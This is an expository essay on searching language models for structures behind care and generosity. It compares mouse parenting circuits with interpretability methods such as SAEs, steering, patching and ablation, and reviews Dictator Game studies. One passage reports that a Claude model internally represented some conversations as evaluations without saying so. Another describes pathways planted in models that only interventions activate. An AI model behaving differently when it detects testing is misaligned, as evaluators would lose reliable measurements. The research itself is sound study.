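Crossing water to reach an unrelated pup fits the biological definition of altruism, which is behavior that benefits the recipient and disadvantages the helper, but it does not reveal the helper's motive. Pups are strong rewards for rodents, so a mouse might cross water to reach one just as it might to reach food. Parents might also be seeking a reward, so finding that parenting and comforting share cells cannot show that either behavior is for the other animal's sake. These experiments also do not test for a disposition to act for another's sake.

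### What brain imaging adds in people

Brain scans can at least show whether related regions respond in humans. Jamieson and Kohl report that infant cues activate the VTA and ventral striatum in mothers, often more strongly when the infant is their own. These responses correlate with measures of the parent's attachment to the infant. In an experiment described by Kuroda and colleagues, family scenarios that evoked affection activated an area that included the preoptic region and anterior hypothalamus. How pleasant or unpleasant the emotion was could not by itself explain this activation.

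Results in fathers may differ somewhat. PsyPost's *First time fathers show distinct brain responses to their own babies* describes a small study in which patterns of activity in visual, social and reward areas distinguished a father's own infant from other people. The fathers' responses may have been more concentrated in the cortex than mothers' responses.

Such studies cannot establish that the activity causes care. A region might become active because an infant's face attracts attention or brings back memories, and the parent might care for the infant just as well without it. Scans also combine the signals of many neurons, so parenting and comforting could activate the same spot while using different cells. This is a serious limitation in the MPOA, where mouse experiments have found cells with different functions side by side.

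Giving people a drug before a scan is a partial exception, because it changes brain activity instead of only observing it. *Oxytocin and the Neurobiology of Prosocial Behavior* reports that oxytocin given through the nose alters how the amygdala and striatum respond to infants. Such experiments can show that oxytocin affects those responses, but not that the responses produce care.

Geng and colleagues point to imaging studies in which unusually altruistic people had larger amygdalas that responded more strongly to others' distress, and in which VTA activity correlated with concern for others. Fadok says these findings are consistent with the mouse pathway but do not establish that humans have the same circuit.

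### One circuit for one behavior?

Jamieson and Kohl conclude that the overlap between parenting cells and other cells in the hypothalamus is evidence against "a simple one-circuit-one-behaviour view". They suggest that behaviors may differ because context and internal state recruit shared cells in different ways, rather than because each behavior has its own cells. The same neuron might then help a mouse groom a pup at one time and a frightened cagemate at another.

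The study they cite for this conclusion, by Fangmiao Sun and colleagues, is strong evidence against a parental circuit in which every cell serves only offspring. But the overlap is only partial, so some of the MPOA's cells may still serve only offspring. The overlap also doesn't rule out a circuit dedicated to care for both pups and adults. The stronger evidence against such a circuit comes from findings on mating and torpor, and much of it concerns *Esr1* neurons, which may not be a single functional group.

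## How can one search a neural network for such a structure, and what would each test prove?

A researcher looking for a care circuit in a mouse can start with the MPOA, because half a century of lesion studies has linked it to caring behavior. Language models have no region with comparable evidence behind it, so researchers usually run the model on two sets of texts that differ in care and as little else as possible, then look for activations that differ between the sets.

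The result depends a good deal on how closely the contrasted texts match. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied only one word, "generous" or "selfish", in the instructions for a money-sharing game. Stories about kind and cruel characters cover more of what people mean by care, but they also differ in mood, vocabulary and plot. Researchers have used similar contrasts to find directions for whole character traits, which they call persona vectors.

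### Reading the activations

The simplest way to use a contrast is to subtract one average from the other. Vectors with just two entries are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that at some layer the caring texts average (4, 1) and the comparison texts average (1, 2). The candidate care direction is the difference of means:

v = (4, 1) − (1, 2) = (3, −1)

Suppose a new text has activations h = (2, 2). Its score along v is the sum of the products of matching entries, h · v = 6 − 2 = 4. The caring average scores 11 and the comparison average scores 1, so the new text looks more like the comparison texts.

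A linear probe is a small classifier that does a similar job. It multiplies h by a set of weights w, adds a constant b, and turns the result into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training sets w and b to sort the labeled examples as accurately as possible. If it gave w = v and b = −6, the boundary would lie halfway between the two averages, and the new text would score 4 − 6 = −2, or about a 12% chance of being a caring text. Usually w differs from v, because a probe can give less weight to entries that vary for unrelated reasons.

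A good probe score shows only that the information is there. The probe might rely on something incidental to caring texts, such as their many first names, or on information that the model's later layers don't use. For this reason, researchers who find features by correlation often use interventions as the final test of whether those features are meaningful (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*).

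Some newer tools don't require a contrast. Anthropic's Jacobian lens lists the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably picks up intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so if the tool described an activation as "concern for the user", that would be a lead to test by other means.

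### Features that split or go missing

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no contrast either. An SAE approximates h as a sum of features, each with its own direction d and a strength f that is usually zero:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

To find the features most involved in a contrast, a researcher can compute v · d for each one and rank them.

However, the list can be misleading. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes two common faults. In feature splitting, an SAE learns features for commas and for question marks but none for punctuation in general. In feature absorption, it learns a general feature that fails to activate in some cases it should cover. If one feature responds to the name "Lily", the feature for female names may respond to all of them except "Lily". Training encourages this because it penalizes nonzero entries, so one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than two. A feature for "someone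 needs help" could likewise fail to activate for a lost child because a narrower feature already covers lost children.

Checking features one at a time does not reveal that an SAE has split a concept. *DECODE* (2026) describes splits with arbitrary boundaries, in which each half looks like a clean concept when examined alone. Bigger SAEs tend to split concepts more. According to *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), an accurate SAE can't avoid splitting a concept that spans more dimensions than the number of features the SAE may use at once. Care could well be such a concept, since it might vary with who is in need, how urgent the need is, and what would help.

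SAEs can also merge two factors into a single feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that this may happen when the factors often occur together. In a model trained to be both polite and helpful, a "care" feature might partly be a politeness feature. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, reduced splitting and absorption by penalizing similar features that activate together, without making the reconstruction worse.

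Neuroscientists face a similar difficulty with genetic markers. Kohl suspects that they sometimes choose a marker because a suitable line of mice already exists, and an interpretability researcher may likewise choose an SAE because it is already available.

Two leading teams have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety soon, such as tracing the causes of unwanted behavior. So neither team is likely to produce a complete list of a model's parts soon, in which someone could look up "care".

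In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata doubts that SAEs are needed at all. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that they can understand most neurons directly. In one family of image models, ordinary design improvements made 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer some support from language models, though on a task far simpler than caring. In each of four models, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on whether the model judged a statement true or false.

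### Changing the activations

Steering the example above with strength α = 0.5 gives:

h + αv = (2, 2) + 0.5 × (3, −1) = (3.5, 1.5)

The score along v rises from 4 to 9, most of the way to the caring average. A negative α pushes the other way.

Ablating a direction removes whatever part of h lies along it. Since h · v = 4 and v · v = 10, that part is 0.4 × v:

h − 0.4v = (2, 2) − (1.2, −0.4) = (0.8, 2.4)

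The new score is 3 × 0.8 − 2.4 = 0. Anything the model represents at right angles to v is unchanged.

Activation patching avoids invented values by borrowing real ones. Suppose one prompt reads "My neighbor has locked herself out and it's freezing", and a comparison prompt reads "My neighbor has let herself in and it's freezing". The researcher patches activations from the first run into the second and measures how much of the first response returns:

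share restored = (patched − comparison) / (original − comparison)

If the model offers help with probability 0.8 on the first prompt, 0.2 on the second and 0.65 after patching, the patch restores 0.45 / 0.6, or 75%, of the difference. The share can exceed 100% if patching raises the probability above 0.8. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that the choice of comparison prompt essentially defines the task. Replacing the neighbor with a burglar would test whom the model helps rather than whether it notices a need.

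These interventions can also trace how features affect one another. A researcher changes one feature and records the features in later layers as well as the final answer. She can let the change spread to measure its total effect, or hold everything in between at its original values to isolate the direct effect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported, as a preliminary result, that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering with it will change the model's behavior.

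### Six tests in order

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that strong evidence for a circuit comes from combining several interventions. Patching should restore the behavior, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples.

| Test | How to run it | What a pass would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The structure is present | Compare activations on caring texts and matched controls | The model encodes some difference between them |
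| 2. It responds to others' need | Vary need and kind words separately | It tracks someone's situation and not just vocabulary |
| 3. Activating it produces help | Steer or patch at several strengths | It can cause helpful actions |
| 4. Removing it abolishes help and spares other abilities | Ablate it, then test helping and much else | Help depends on it, and little else does |
| 5. It works across situations | Repeat tests 2 to 4 on situations that played no part in finding it | The result does not belong to one task |
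| 6. It is active in ordinary use | Record and ablate it when no one has asked for kindness | The model relies on it without prompting |

### Need or words about kindness?

A direction that responds strongly to kind words but weakly to descriptions of need would pass the first test and fail the second. For example, it might respond strongly to a greeting card that mentions no one in need, but weakly to "He's been out on the step since six with no coat."

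Distress is harder to rule out than vocabulary as an explanation for an apparent care direction. *The Pain Axis* (Berg, 2026) looked for a pain direction in 25 open-weight models, using controls for fear, sadness, unpleasant events and several other things. The pain direction responded to harm aimed at the model but not to suffering in the user. The directions for fear and negative emotion did the reverse. A researcher who built a care direction from stories about suffering people might therefore find a direction for fear or negative emotion instead.

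The test needs cases where someone needs help without showing distress, such as a toddler walking happily toward a pond, and cases where someone shows distress without needing help, such as a person crying at a film. Kohl and colleagues used pup-sized crackers as this kind of control in their recordings.

### When activation produces help for the wrong reason

Steering toward care might make a model write "I'm so sorry to hear that" more often without giving better help. The model would then resemble the male mice that climbed a barrier to reach pups and attacked them. To measure care usefully, researchers have to score what the person in need receives, preferably in a task where helping makes it harder for the model to achieve something else it was asked to do.

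A steering experiment should also report results for a range of steering strengths (values of α), including those at which the text starts to become incoherent, because the effect may depend on the strength. In male mice, for example, the strength of stimulation in the medial amygdala can determine whether the animal grooms a pup or kills it.

The intervention may also put the network into a state it would never reach by itself. In a geometric example from Grant and colleagues, a model's natural activations all lie within a circle of radius 1, and two of them, measured from its center, are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Patching the first entry of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the center and so outside the circle, although both entries came from real runs. Grant and colleagues found that patching with mean differences, reconstructing activations with SAEs, and a more elaborate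 kind of patching all shifted activations away from their natural range. This may be harmless if the shift doesn't affect the rest of the network, but it may also activate pathways the model doesn't normally use.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models chose between "he" and "she", or "is" and "are", as they had before. But some interventions activated the pathways and produced the expected answer through them. The obvious check, measuring how far an intervention moved the activations from the nearest natural ones, was worse than chance at identifying these cases on the pronoun task.

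Searches for whichever direction best produces the desired answer were especially vulnerable. With the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of such a search's successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. The problem was much rarer in unaltered models. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on one task relied on such neurons, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from using the genuine direction. These figures may be too low, because their check can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. Moderate steering along a difference of means seems safer than a search trained to produce generous answers.

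### When removal shows too little or too much

If removing a component makes no difference, the model may have a backup. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. When an attention layer was ablated, a later one often contributed more, and other layers that normally suppress the answer did so less. In the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of what was lost.

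*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a simple calculation. If a component adds 0.5 to the score of the right answer and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. Someone who measured only the drop in the final score would underestimate the component's contribution by more than half.

Brains also have backup structures. In monkeys, either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus can trigger rapid eye movements. *Methods matter* reports that destroying one of them causes only a temporary deficit, whereas destroying both causes a lasting one. Compensation can also be immediate. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which silencing hippocampal cells linked to a place where animals had received cocaine made previously quiet cells active. Researchers looking for a care structure in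 a model should therefore ablate candidates together as well as one at a time.

Ahmad and colleagues think that "backup" is often the wrong description. In their account, some components oppose a signal even in the intact model, and this opposition fades as the signal weakens. A component's contribution follows a straight line:

E = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the signal is intact, 0 when it is gone and −1 when it is reversed. If own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5, the component subtracts 1 from the answer's score in the intact model and adds 0.5 when the signal is gone. It would look like a backup component that had just switched on, although its rule never changed. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The evidence comes mostly from tasks that involve judging whether statements are true, so it may not extend to helping.

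The same scale shows why ablation may do more than remove a signal. Suppose the score along a care direction is 5 for a message from someone in need and 1 for a matched message from someone who is fine, so the midpoint is 3. Ablation sets the score to zero, which gives λ = (0 − 3) / 2 = −1.5, below the −1 for the message from someone who is fine. If the model then stopped helping, the researcher might have pushed it past indifference rather than only removing care. Setting the score to 3 would be a fairer test because it favors neither message.

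Sudden removal can also make an unnecessary component look essential. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) describes rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. The rats performed badly when a drug silenced their motor cortex. Yet rats whose motor cortex had been destroyed could still do the task when tested five to ten days later, without practice in between. One rat went through both procedures, with the same result.

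In zebra finches, silencing a brain region called Nif ruined the birds' songs, but birds with permanent damage to Nif sang normally within two days. In recordings, a second region that receives signals from Nif was badly disturbed just after the damage and recovered over the next few days. The song depended on this second region, which the sudden loss of Nif's signals had disrupted.

Ablating other directions in a language model by the same amount would help show whether a drop in helping was specific to the care direction or a side effect of ablation. A researcher could also retrain the model briefly with the direction still ablated, but a recovery would be ambiguous. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes the same ambiguity in animals, where recovery after a lesion could mean either that the lesioned area was never directly involved or that another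 area took over.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Showing that a structure serves only care requires testing many other abilities. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscience's methods on a simulation of the chip that ran an early Atari game system. Engineers understand this chip completely, so the results could be checked against how it actually works. Jonas and Kording removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start.

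Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. This does not make any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor", because each performs an elementary step, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to use and another did not. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would carry over to other games.

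A care direction could look selective only because the tests were too narrow. If ablating it stopped a model from helping but left its arithmetic intact, the direction might still serve politeness, following instructions or recognizing emotions. A fair test would include those abilities because they are closer to care than arithmetic is. Researchers needed a mating test to show that male mice without most of their galanin neurons had lost more than parenting.

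The situations also need to vary. A structure found with money-sharing games should also affect whether the model warns a stranger about spoiled food or tells a tired programmer that her backup has failed. An SAE feature may miss some of these cases even if the model has a broader structure for care, so a failure is clearer evidence against the feature than against the broader structure.

### What happens when no one asks for kindness

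Steering shows what a structure can do, and recordings from ordinary use help show what it normally does. The two can differ, as they did for the galanin projection to the ventral tegmental area. In an extreme case, the pathways that Liu and Chen planted could produce the right answer under intervention but did nothing on any of the ordinary prompts.

A structure may still be necessary for caring behavior even if it is inactive during that behavior. Mice need galanin neurons for crouching even though crouching does not activate them, and a language model might likewise detect someone's need once and act on it many sentences later. To test for this, researchers would have to record the structure's activity across a whole conversation and then ablate it at different points.

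A model may represent a conversation as a test even when it looks ordinary to the researcher. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found signs in its activations that it represented some conversations as evaluations, although its answers did not mention this. A model's helpfulness in such conversations may be a poor guide to its helpfulness elsewhere. Checking for these signs would make this last test more convincing, and so would using real conversations.

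### A representation, a role or a disposition

One hypothetical model only represents care, for instance to predict what a devoted nurse in a novel will do. A second plays a caring assistant because its training made that the default character. A third is disposed to care about others.

All three models would probably pass the first two tests, since predicting what the nurse does requires working out who needs help. All three could also pass the third. Steering the first model toward care makes it more likely to continue the text with a caring character, and caring characters help people. The first model might fail the removal test if its ordinary answers never depended on the representation. But the model playing a role would pass that test and the others for as long as the role lasted.

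A more telling experiment would keep the other person's need the same and change the model's role. The model might write as a ruthless negotiator while someone in the scene, irrelevant to the deal, is about to take the wrong medicine. The candidate structure's effect on what the model does should weaken or vanish if the structure belongs to the assistant character, but persist, whatever the new character's tone, if it belongs to something more stable. A role that survived every such change would be hard to tell from a disposition, but no set of experiments can cover them all.

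Removing the structure could also separate the concept of caring from the tendency to care, as amygdala damage did with fear in patient S.M. If the model could still explain kindness and write kind characters but no longer helped anyone, the structure did more than represent the concept. If the model also lost its understanding of kindness, the researcher might have removed only the concept, which helping also requires.

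Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, proposes a stricter standard for emotion, which could also apply to care. In animals, an emotion reorganizes attention, motivation and decision speed. Gross argues that the emotion representations found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 alter its output without that wider reorganization. By this standard, a caring state should change what a model looks for and what it does next, as well as how warmly it writes.

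Berg's work on pain suggests how to test for this. He fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models, steered them along the pain direction and gave them a button to relieve it. They pressed it even when doing so made their next answer worse or harmed the user. They pressed it again much less often if it had removed the steering, although no one told them whether it had. A similar test for care would let the model try to relieve someone else's need and make some of its attempts fail without telling it. A model acting for the other's good should check the result and keep trying until the need is met, while one only producing caring text might stop after the first kind gesture. But Berg steered his models, so a test of an existing disposition would have to leave the activations unchanged.

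## Have features behind generous choices been found in language models?

Zhang and colleagues have made the most detailed search for features behind generous choices. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, as it played the Dictator Game. In this game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to an anonymous second player, who has no say. A purely selfish player would give nothing, yet people give about 28% on average. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests reasoning models on the game, notes that giving may reflect fairness norms or a concern for self-image as well as generosity.

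The researchers told the model only that it was a decision maker paired with another player, and asked it to split $100 with that player by answering with one whole number. They averaged the ten most likely answers, weighted by probability. By this measure, the model gave away 46.4% of its money. It gave 49.1% when they called it a "generous" decision maker and 22.1% when they called it a "selfish" one.

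Calling the model generous rather than selfish made a difference of 27 points, but 24.3 of those points lie between the neutral and selfish conditions, so calling it generous hardly changed what it did.

### From one word to 2,048 features

At each layer, Zhang and colleagues took the activations at the last position before the answer and subtracted those under the "selfish" prompt from those under the "generous" one. They then measured how far this difference extended along each SAE feature. The SAE had about 262,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, or about 8.4 million in all.

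To discard features that depended on exact wording, the researchers repeated the comparison with eight variants. Some changed the sum to $20, $70 or $128, some used "prosocial" or "egoistic", and others rephrased the question. In every variant, a feature had to be active for at least one of the two adjectives, and the difference between them had to have the same sign. The researchers kept the 2,048 features with the largest average scores, or 0.024% of the total. Most are in the middle layers, with a peak around layer 20.

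The team next sorted the features using psychology's distinction between quick, intuitive judgment ("System 1") and slow reasoning ("System 2"). They gave the model 90 questions of the first kind, such as whether a film review was positive, and 90 of the second, such as arithmetic problems. A feature's index was

D = (reasoning questions − quick questions) / (reasoning questions + quick questions)

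counting only the questions on which the feature was active. A feature active on 40 reasoning questions and 10 quick ones would score 30/50, or 0.6. Only 983 features were active often enough to rank. The top third became the 328 reasoning features and the bottom third the 327 quick-judgment features.

Zhang and colleagues also checked which words each feature made more likely. Both reasoning and quick-judgment features promoted words associated with self-interest, such as "zero" or "nothing", but the features that promoted fairness words, such as "split" or "half", were mostly reasoning features. Features linked to sentiment tended to promote negative words such as "sorry" and "reluctant".

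Some of these features look more like parts of the answer than reasons for it. One in layer 28 promotes "zero" and "0", and one in layer 23 promotes "split" and "50". This is unsurprising because the activations come from the position just before the model writes its number. If one prompt leads to 50 and the other to a much lower number, comparing their activations at that position will pick up the upcoming answers as well as whatever produced them.

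### Patching and steering

To test what the features cause, the researchers ran the model on the generous prompt but replaced the values of chosen features with those from the selfish prompt.

| Features replaced | Average share given away |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| All 2,048 | 30.5% |
| Reasoning and quick-judgment features together (655) | 30.3% |
| Reasoning features (328) | 38.8% |
| Quick-judgment features (327) | 48.1% |
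| Random unclassified features (327) | 48.6% |

Patching all the features closed 69% of the gap between the two prompts, so they account for much of the effect of the word "selfish". The reasoning features alone cut giving by 10.3 points, compared with 1.0 for the quick-judgment features and 0.5 for the random ones. The random features are a fairly demanding control because they came from the same set of 2,048, but the researchers matched them to the other groups only by number. The reasoning features are also concentrated in later layers than the quick-judgment features, so their larger effect may come partly from being closer to the output.

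The quick-judgment features probably affect giving more than patching them alone suggests. The separate effects of the two groups add up to 11.3 points, but patching both groups together cut giving by 18.8 points, perhaps because each group can partly make up for a change in the other.

Patching strategy features also changed the model's giving considerably, while patching sentiment features had almost no effect. This is some evidence against the idea that the model gives out of anything like sympathy, but the features were sorted crudely. A feature counted as sentiment if any of the ten words it promoted most was on a short list that included "bad" and "nice", unless it also matched a strategy word, in which case it went into the strategy group.

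To steer the model, the team combined the 655 classified features into a single vector and added it while the model read the neutral prompt. Steering in the generous direction made the model's answers cluster at an even split, and steering the other way moved them toward zero. The same vector worked in several other games. In the Trust Game, any money a player sends is tripled, and the recipient may return some of it. The model normally sent 16.4% of its money, compared with 43.2% under generous steering and 2.8% under selfish steering.

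Zhang and colleagues also tested the vector on three reasoning puzzles with whole-number answers. In one, a bat and ball cost $12 together, the bat costs $10 more than the ball, and the model has to find the price of the ball. Steering barely changed the answers, so the vector does not simply make the model write larger or smaller numbers.

### Generosity, fairness or an instruction?

These experiments pass two of the six tests in the previous section. The features are present, and changing them changes what the other player receives. It is less clear whether they relate to concern for that player.

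The features may encode an instruction. Every prompt used to find them included an instruction about what kind of decision maker to be, and the eight variants differed only in how they gave it. The vector's success under the neutral prompt does not rule this out, since adding the model's internal representation of "be selfish" should have much the same effect as writing those words in the prompt.

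The features might instead encode a fairness norm. Both the word "generous" and generous steering moved the model only as far as an even split. Llama gave away 46.4% when each dollar was worth a dollar to the recipient, but sent only 16.4% in the Trust Game, where each dollar became three. An agent that valued the other player's gain should have sent more in the Trust Game. A habit of splitting money evenly would explain the first figure but doesn't obviously apply to the second.

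The test for selectivity gives a more worrying result. In the appendix, Zhang and colleagues apply the vector to two tasks that involve no other person. In one, the model divides $100 between a safe asset and a gamble that either doubles the money or loses it. In the other, it chooses how much to take today and how much to invest for a year at 10% interest. They plot the results without giving averages and say the results fit evidence that preferences in different economic domains can be correlated, so steering seems to have affected these choices too.

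Correlated preferences are one explanation. Another is that the vector may control how much of a sum the model gives up, regardless of who or what receives it. In both tasks, as in the Dictator and Trust Games, the number the model writes is the amount it gives up, at least for now. The reasoning puzzles can't rule out the second explanation, because they have one right answer and don't involve giving anything up.

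Zhang and colleagues showed that patching in the features' values from the selfish prompt reduces giving, but they did not test whether ordinary giving needs these features. Testing that would require removing the features under the neutral prompt and checking whether giving falls from 46.4%. It might not fall if the model has another way of splitting money evenly and the features matter only when a prompt mentions selfishness.

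The second test, whether the structure responds to need, was impossible in this design because the recipient was always the same anonymous player. Telling the model that the recipient has lost her wallet, or is already rich, would show whether the features respond to need.

### How stable are the choices?

A feature can explain a stable tendency in a model only if the model has that tendency. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, gave the Dictator Game to eight models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. They used ten neutral wordings and varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model). Most of the models tended toward an even split. DeepSeek and Claude rarely departed from it, but Gemini, Grok and to some extent Mixtral were erratic. Gemini was far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was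 "Bitcoin", although these are the same currency. It also gave away a larger share of larger sums, whereas people tend to give away a smaller share.

Einwiller and colleagues suggest that models may treat fairness as the safe answer, or may have no self-interest to overcome. The second point affects every study that uses this game, because a language model cannot spend the money and so loses nothing by giving it away.

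*What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), found similar instability in open-weight models. Most offered close to half, though Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing. Mistral Small 3.1 advised another player to offer almost nothing, but offered about 44% itself when asked to take that player's role. The recipient was the same in both cases but the model's role had changed, which is hard to reconcile with a steady concern for the recipient.

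When Cook and colleagues disguised the game as a currency trade, offers fell toward zero. A caring person might also see no reason to give an institutional buyer a discount, which weakens this result as evidence against concern for others. But the models sometimes cited research on such games when explaining their offers in the undisguised version, and the disguise seems to have lowered offers partly by making the models less likely to draw on that research. Some of their apparent generosity may come from knowledge of how people behave in experiments.

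The same paper offers a way to separate fairness from generosity. If p is the share offered, the value of an offer to the model is

v(p) = (1 − p) − a · max(1 − 2p, 0) − b · max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is what the model keeps. The second is a penalty for offering less than half, and the third is a penalty for offering more. For Microsoft's Phi 4, the estimates are about a = 1.5 and b = 1.8. Offering nothing is then worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, offering half is worth 0.5, and offering 60% is worth 0.4 − 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.04. In people, a and b are typically 0.5 or less. An agent that simply wanted the recipient to do well would have no reason to penalize offers above half, so Phi 4's choices look more like a preference for equal shares.

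Cook and colleagues also built steering directions by contrasting "fair and equitable" with "rationally optimizing" in the currency trade. These directions shifted offers in the ordinary Dictator Game in four models, though Gemma 3 moved toward an even split only at extreme steering strengths. The directions had only slight effects on the currency trade itself. Cook and colleagues think this is because that scenario already pushes models too strongly toward self-interest.

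### A steering result that may be noise

Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, got less clear results with the same Llama model that Zhang and colleagues used. The model played a man or woman of a given age who could give another player up to $20, or in some trials take up to $20. It worked out both players' final totals correctly in only 571 of 1,000 trials. In those trials, it gave nothing 35% of the time and gave half in the other 65%. Inside the model, whether the rules were "give" or "take" was much more closely tied to the decision than the character's gender or age.

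Ma then took the difference between activations for female and male characters and kept only the part along the direction separating trials in which the model gave half from trials in which it gave nothing. Ma added this vector at 61 strengths in each of 31 layers, for 1,891 combinations, and ran 1,000 trials of each. In 315 combinations, female characters were significantly more likely than male ones to give something, and in 5 they were significantly less likely. But steering away from "female" produced this result about as often as steering toward it, and steering strength was almost uncorrelated with the size of the effect.

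Ma attributes this to complex interactions inside the model, but there may be a simpler explanation. Ma's formula adds the same vector for every character the model plays, so steering should change how often the model gives, but not the gap between women and men. Before any steering, female characters were already slightly, though not significantly, more likely to give. If that small gap is real and steering didn't change it, about a fifth of experiments this size should find it significant by chance, nearly all in the same direction. Ma found a significant gap in 17%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether generosity can be steered, and a reason for caution about searches that try many layers and strengths.

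### Altruism and empathy directions

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, derived a vector for altruism from everyday dilemmas instead of a money game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 dilemmas on topics such as charity, volunteering and helping coworkers. The researchers collected answers under altruistic and non-altruistic instructions, then took the difference between the average activations that the two sets of answers produced in Qwen 2.5-7B. Adding this vector at layer 20 raised the model's giving in the Dictator Game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100.

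This is better evidence of generosity than Zhang and colleagues' steering because the vector carried over from ordinary dilemmas to money games and led the model to give away more than half. But the vector still came from instructions about how to behave.

Steering Qwen away from altruism had weak effects, and steering it strongly away made it offer more money in two of the games. Sun and Zhang suspect that altruism and selfishness lie along different directions. If that is also true of Llama, the features Zhang and colleagues found may relate more to selfishness than to altruism, since the word "selfish" produced most of their contrast.

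Sun and Zhang also found that steering can change a model's words more than its choices. In one game, Qwen had already cost the other player $100 and could choose how much to repay. Strong steering tripled the altruism rating that another model gave Qwen's answers, but raised the repayment by only 50%. A forgiveness vector built in the same way made Qwen sound more forgiving toward a player who had betrayed its trust, but Qwen sent that player less money.

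Another vector represented the expectation that other players would be altruistic. It changed Qwen's predictions about others more than the altruism vector did. Qwen therefore seems to represent its own generosity partly separately from other players', and a single representation of altruism as a general topic would not explain this.

*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) used scenarios in which helping someone conflicted with the model's task. In one, the model is collecting coins when it sees someone being harassed. Cadile found directions by contrasting texts written under instructions to prioritize human wellbeing with texts written under instructions to prioritize efficiency. These directions separated 15 new pairs of texts almost perfectly in three small models. But the test was so small that one in twenty random directions scored at least 0.857, on a scale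 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Steering succeeded in 65.3% of cases in Qwen 2.5-7B and 61.7% in Phi-3. In a version of Llama without safety training, steering toward empathy worked 94.4% of the time, but steering away from it produced empty replies or a single repeated word. Cadile suspects that the Phi-3 direction may measure "absence of task focus" instead of empathy. If so, a model that abandoned the coins for any other reason would also score as empathic.

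Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, compared more and less empathic replies to people seeking support online instead of using instructions. They built separate directions for acknowledging feelings, interpreting the person's situation and asking about it. All three worked in three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, but they interfered with one another. Steering Llama toward asking questions raised its score for questions by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2, and lowered its score for acknowledging feelings by 0.225. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) likewise reports that directions useful for detecting empathy have, at best, a partial effect on automated empathy scores when used for steering.

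Ha and colleagues also assigned the models various personas. The personas changed the models' empathy scores considerably, but only about 3% of the resulting change in activations lay along the three empathy directions. A persona evidently changes much besides these components of empathy. Zhang and colleagues also derived their features from a persona word, so many of those features could reflect changes unrelated to regard for others.

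### Experiments still missing

Sun and Zhang, Cook and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all altered models' activations and so changed how much money the models gave away. Their models came from several companies, so the Llama result is unlikely to be specific to one network or one SAE. In the studies of both giving and empathy, the most effective layers tend to be at or slightly past the middle of the network.

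But these three teams, Cadile, and Ha and colleagues did not vary how badly the other person needed help while keeping the instructions the same. None of them removed a direction from a model under neutral instructions and then checked both whether the model still helped and whether it remained polite, followed instructions and recognized emotions. They all used fairly small open-weight models, so their results may not carry over to the strongest current ones.

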